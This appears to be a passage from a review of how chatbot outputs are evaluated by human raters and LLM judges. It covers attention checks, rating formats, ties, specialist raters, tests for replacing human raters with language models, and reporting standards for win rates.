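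Hidden items with expert answers test workers' judgment as well as their attention. In *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access*, Joko (2026) had 109 Prolific workers rate 467 conversations with film recommendation systems. Workers first passed a quiz on the definitions of the qualities they would rate. Joko mixed in conversations that experts had already rated and excluded workers who agreed with the experts less than 30% of the time.

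That threshold is very low. The rating scales had two to five options, so a worker who clicked at random would match the experts about 31% of the time, and about half of such workers would pass. These estimates assume that agreement means giving exactly the same rating and that the hidden items had the usual mix of scales.

Average alpha was 0.436, compared with 0.327 in an earlier dataset that used the same seven qualities. Joko attributes the improvement to better annotation, but the earlier raters judged conversations between people, while Joko's raters judged nine systems of varying quality. Raters agree more easily when differences in quality are large, so the comparison doesn't show how much the quiz or the hidden items helped.

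Schroeder and colleagues took their hidden items from cases on which nearly all earlier raters had agreed, such as 13 or 14 out of 15. These items fairly test whether workers understand the task, but they don't show much about how workers handle hard cases. *Play Favorites* (2025) allowed for expert disagreement by accepting any rating between the lowest and highest of three expert ratings, but this rule is most lenient where the experts disagree most. On a five-point scale, expert ratings of 2, 3 and 5 would make four of the five possible answers correct.

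Many preferences have no right answer, which *Users as Annotators* (2025) identifies as a basic difficulty in checking preference data. Test items with known answers, hidden among the real ones, can show whether a rater notices a false date, but not whether the rater is right to prefer a shorter poem.

### Rating formats

A better format might help careful raters to notice real differences. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, tested five formats on BlenderBot, an early chatbot from Facebook. They compared the main version with one that wrote shorter replies, a much smaller one and one without training on conversations. They expected the main version to be better each time, so they treated a higher win rate as a sign of a more sensitive format. These are its win rates when workers said which chatbot they would prefer for a long conversation:

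| Format | Against shorter replies | Against smaller model | Against no conversation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two replies at each turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Choose between two whole conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Choose between two conversations in which each chatbot talks to itself | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Judge one chatbot's replies at each turn | 55% | 59% | 64% |
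| Score one chatbot after the conversation | 58% | 60% | 71% |

No format was best for every comparison. Having workers choose a reply at each turn worked well for identifying the model without conversation training, probably because its replies often made little sense and workers noticed this during the chat. Showing answers side by side made differences in length more obvious.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Comparisons in the first row typically use about 40 conversations, so a result near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 16 points, and the differences in the middle column could be due to chance. The researchers also counted the winner of most turns as the winner of the whole conversation, which by itself raises win rates. For example, a model that independently wins each of five turns 67% of the time will win the majority of turns in 79% of conversations.

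A format that separates models well may also exaggerate a bias. If workers favor replies just for being long, showing two side by side will make the longer one win more decisively without making the ratings more accurate. The experiment can't rule this out because Smith and colleagues had no independent measure of which replies were better.

In an earlier trial, *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, Santhanam and Shaikh (2019) compared four ways of scoring replies in 50 Reddit conversations, each used by a separate group of 40 Mechanical Turk workers. One group used a six-point scale, and another ranked the replies from best to worst. The other two gave each reply any number from 0 to 999, relative to a human reply whose value was always 100 for one group and set by a formula for the other.

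For coherence, reliability was 0.77 on the six-point scale, 0.80 for ranking, 0.92 with the fixed value of 100 and 0.81 with the calculated value. Santhanam and Shaikh conclude that continuous scales give more consistent ratings. If these figures describe the average of 40 workers, as such high values suggest, a single worker's ratings would have a reliability of about 0.08 on the six-point scale and 0.22 with the fixed value.

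Part of that gain in agreement may come from workers all starting from the same reference number. With the fixed value of 100, scores for readability and coherence had a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.10 on the six-point scale. The researchers suspect that the number pulled both scores towards it. If so, it also made workers worse at telling the two qualities apart.

Chatbots have changed a great deal since both trials, and neither result shows that one format suits every study. Dsouza and Kovatchev later compared choosing between answers with scoring them, using answers from Anthropic's data, and found little difference in how much raters agreed.

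### Separate questions, written reasons and ties

When raters don't know whether "better" means more accurate or more pleasant, researchers can ask about each quality separately. In *Safe RLHF*, separate questions raised agreement by five to seven points. But asking separately doesn't always produce distinct ratings. Smith and colleagues asked workers which reply they preferred, which sounded more human and which was more interesting. When they put each question to different workers, the win rates were mostly similar. Workers who saw all three questions together made sharper distinctions, marking 70% of the main model's replies as engaging and 70% as human-like, but only 44% as interesting. Seeing the questions side by side may have made the differences between them clearer.

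Asking raters about accuracy separately doesn't give them the knowledge they need to judge it. Wu and Aji's workers barely lowered their ratings for answers with major errors, even when asked about accuracy alone.

Written reasons help researchers see what raters reward. In Smith and colleagues' length comparison, workers' reasons often included words such as "information" and "detailed", although someone who prefers long replies without reading them closely could write the same thing.

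Employers can also audit the reasons raters give for their choices. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced a large preference dataset, raters explained 28% of their choices. Auditors graded the explanations and removed raters who repeatedly gave poor ones, copied text or seemed to use AI. This and other checks led to the removal of more than 350 people. The removals don't show whether the remaining choices were more accurate, and a rater could use a chatbot to write a convincing reason for either answer.

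A tie button lets raters avoid guessing, but it doesn't distinguish "these are equally good" from "I can't tell". In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) collected ratings that show why this distinction matters. They generated pairs of long factual answers and put errors into one answer in each pair, so a tie was never correct. Three people rated every pair. The raters called ties 18% of the time and chose the correct answer in 76.8% of the other cases. Guessing instead of calling ties would have lowered their accuracy to about 72%.

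A separate "can't tell" button would preserve that gain and show how often raters were unable to judge an answer. Researchers would have to report the abstentions, because a model that writes difficult answers could otherwise benefit when raters abstain instead of judging its errors. Neither Findeis and colleagues nor Smith and colleagues tested such a button.

### What specialists add and what they cost

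Hiring specialists is an expensive way to reduce random error. If crowdworkers are wrong a fifth of the time, one perfect judgment provides about as much evidence that one chatbot leads another as 2.8 crowd judgments. At ALMoST's rate of 44 cents per judgment, those 2.8 judgments cost $1.23. A specialist who earns $60 an hour and spends three minutes on a pair costs $3, before recruitment costs.

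The argument for using specialists is that most crowdworkers make some of the same errors, which extra votes can't correct. If nearly everyone without medical training would believe a false claim about a drug, a doctor who can recognise the error is far more useful than three crowdworkers.

The extra cost limits the range of prompts that can be rated. With $1,000, a researcher could buy about 2,270 judgments at 44 cents each or 333 at $3. Specialists' expertise is also limited to their own field, so doctors are no better qualified than crowdworkers to check an answer about taxes.

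Specialists can narrow the range of viewpoints too. Smith and colleagues note that experts tend to agree more and to produce clearer differences between models, but may not be the chatbot's intended users. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, trained writers and general readers reached opposite verdicts on AI fiction, so an all-expert panel would have missed the general readers' view. Experience with rating doesn't always help either. Santhanam and Shaikh found that workers who had rated chatbots before were less consistent than those who hadn't, though the two groups differed in size.

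Researchers could instead give ordinary raters the evidence they need. In Islam and Song's study, workers saw the relevant parts of the videos next to the question, and the differences between the two answers were underlined. This let them focus on a few disputed details without watching hours of video. Of 456 ratings, 93.0% favoured the intended answer, and the majority favoured it in 147 of 152 pairs.

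This is encouraging, but Islam and Song had no comparison group without the aids. The language model that selected the video excerpts had also checked the intended rankings when the researchers built the test. If the model had overlooked evidence for the other answer, workers might not have seen that evidence. The ratings were also fairly expensive, at about $4.70 for three ratings of a pair, and each took about 11 minutes.

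### Testing whether a language model can replace a rater

An LLM judge costs much less than a specialist and doesn't get tired. Researchers often justify using one by reporting how often it agrees with people, but a figure such as 68% is hard to judge without knowing how often another person would have agreed with them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing the model directly with each human rater.

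The test needs at least three people and typically 50 to 100 items. It has five steps:

1. Leave out one person, and use the others' labels as the standard.
2. For each item, measure how well the LLM and the omitted person match that standard.
3. Count how often the LLM does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the LLM. A draw counts for both.
4. Use a statistical test to decide whether the LLM's rate is higher than the person's rate minus an allowance. The allowance is 10 percentage points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled raters and 20 for experts, because people cost more.
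5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The LLM passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose that, over 100 items, the LLM matches the other raters better on 20, the omitted crowdworker matches them better on 15, and the two tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the LLM's rate is 85% and the worker's is 80%. The ten-point allowance raises the LLM's lead from five points to 15, which is statistically significant, so the LLM beats this worker. With three raters, it would have to beat one more to pass.

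Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one way of prompting it. The exception was MT-Bench, where GPT-4o matched the majority label in 68% of cases but beat none of the three experts. This isn't strong evidence that GPT-4o was a bad judge, because most MT-Bench items had only two raters, so leaving one out meant comparing the LLM with a single opinion. The 120 items may have been too few to overcome that noise.

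The test also requires raters who have each labelled many of the same items, which is rare in crowdwork. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *AltRA-Test*. They repeatedly draw three human labels for each item, replace one with the LLM's label and measure how alpha changes. The LLM passes if they can be confident that disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha, has risen by no more than 10%. In trials of 18 models on 20 datasets, 71 of 201 combinations passed with the standard prompt, and 95 passed when each model used its best prompt.

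### When the human labels are wrong

Both tests treat agreement with people as the goal. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge on their test for choices between labels always gives the majority's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

If 70% of raters prefer a well-written falsehood to the true answer in each of a set of pairs, a judge that always chooses the true answer would match a randomly chosen rater 30% of the time. Two randomly chosen raters would agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and a judge that always chose the falsehood would match a rater 70% of the time. If judges had to agree with raters as often as raters agree with each other, the accurate judge would fail and the inaccurate one would pass. Researchers who doubt the human labels therefore can't use agreement with those labels to establish that an LLM judge is accurate.

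When human labels are very noisy, a judge that answers at random can pass the test. With such a judge, only one of the three pairs of raters on each panel still consists of two people, so alpha falls to about a third of its value. If the human alpha is 0.09, it falls by 0.06, which is within the permitted 0.091. Omar and colleagues found the same in simulations when alpha was below 0.1, and recommend using their test only when alpha is at least 0.2. They also state that passing doesn't show that the human labels contain a useful signal.

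The solution is to check the judge on items with known answers. Omar and colleagues did this with a set of images on which people were right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are usually right, but it doesn't show whether the test works for long chatbot answers with errors that most raters miss.

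### Judges that can search and run code

Findeis and colleagues tried to make LLM judges more accurate by giving them tools to check answers. Their system first selects the tools that would help. For factual answers, it splits the text into claims and searches the web for each one. For programs and calculations, it runs code. A language model then chooses an answer based on the results. If no tool seems useful, the system uses an ordinary LLM judge.

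They measured accuracy on pairs in which one answer was known to be better:

| Task and judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers, GPT-4o with a detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Hard programming problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 71% |
| Hard programming problems, GPT-4o with a detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |

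For factual answers, a detailed prompt helped almost as much as the tools did. The prompt included an instruction for the judge to write its own answer before comparing the other two, which may have helped it find errors.

The tools made a much bigger difference in programming, where ordinary judges did worse than guessing. This may be because GPT-4 wrote all the wrong programs while the correct ones came from an existing collection, so judges from the same model family could have favoured a familiar style. Running the code let judges test whether a program worked. Results on hard mathematics problems were mixed, and the judge with the detailed prompt and no tools did better than every judge that used tools.

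The tools also lowered accuracy by up to nine points on simple programming tasks, which ordinary judges already handled well. The researchers examined 30 failures on tasks outside the intended subjects. The judge had chosen the wrong tool in nine of them, and in 18 it made the wrong decision both with and without tools.

The best of these judges were 76.8% accurate on the factual pairs with ties left out, slightly better than the three human raters. But those raters weren't experts, and the study didn't give a second group of people the same search results, which would have shown how much of the human error came from missing information.

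### What a win-rate report should disclose

Readers can't tell which of these remedies a study needed unless its authors describe how they collected the ratings. Zhang, Mille and colleagues completed the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a standard form by Shimorina and Belz (2022) for recording the details of a human evaluation. For a chatbot win rate, the most useful details are these:

| What to report | What readers can learn from it |
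|---|---|
| Number and source of the prompts | Whether the result applies to their own use, and how large the margin of error should be |
| The exact question and instructions | Which quality the win rate measures |
| How the researchers recruited raters, what they paid and how long each pair took | Whether raters could have checked the facts |
| Which checks raters faced, how many failed, and the win rate before and after exclusions | Whether the result depends on who was removed |
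| Wins, losses, ties and abstentions as separate counts | What the win rate would be under another rule for ties |
| Ratings per pair, raw agreement and each model's share of the choices | How much random error to expect |
| The model and full prompt behind any LLM judge | Whether others can repeat the judgments |
| Accuracy on pairs with a known answer | Whether raters noticed the errors that matter |

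It also helps to know when the ratings were collected. Smith and colleagues found that scores for a single chatbot depended heavily on the day they collected them, perhaps because different workers were available, so they tested all four models at the same time. A researcher who compares this month's scores for a new model with last month's for an old one could mistake a difference in workers for a difference in quality. Arena's voters also changed over time, which is why fixed reference models help.

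Repeating an evaluation with new raters shows whether the result is stable. Zhang, Mille and colleagues gave the same task to their screened workers and to the group from CloudResearch. The two groups' scores correlated significantly with each other, but neither group's scores demonstrably correlated with the experts'. Agreement between similar raters can't rule out an error they all make, so researchers also need to include some pairs with known answers, written to resemble the rest and hard enough that careful raters sometimes get them wrong.
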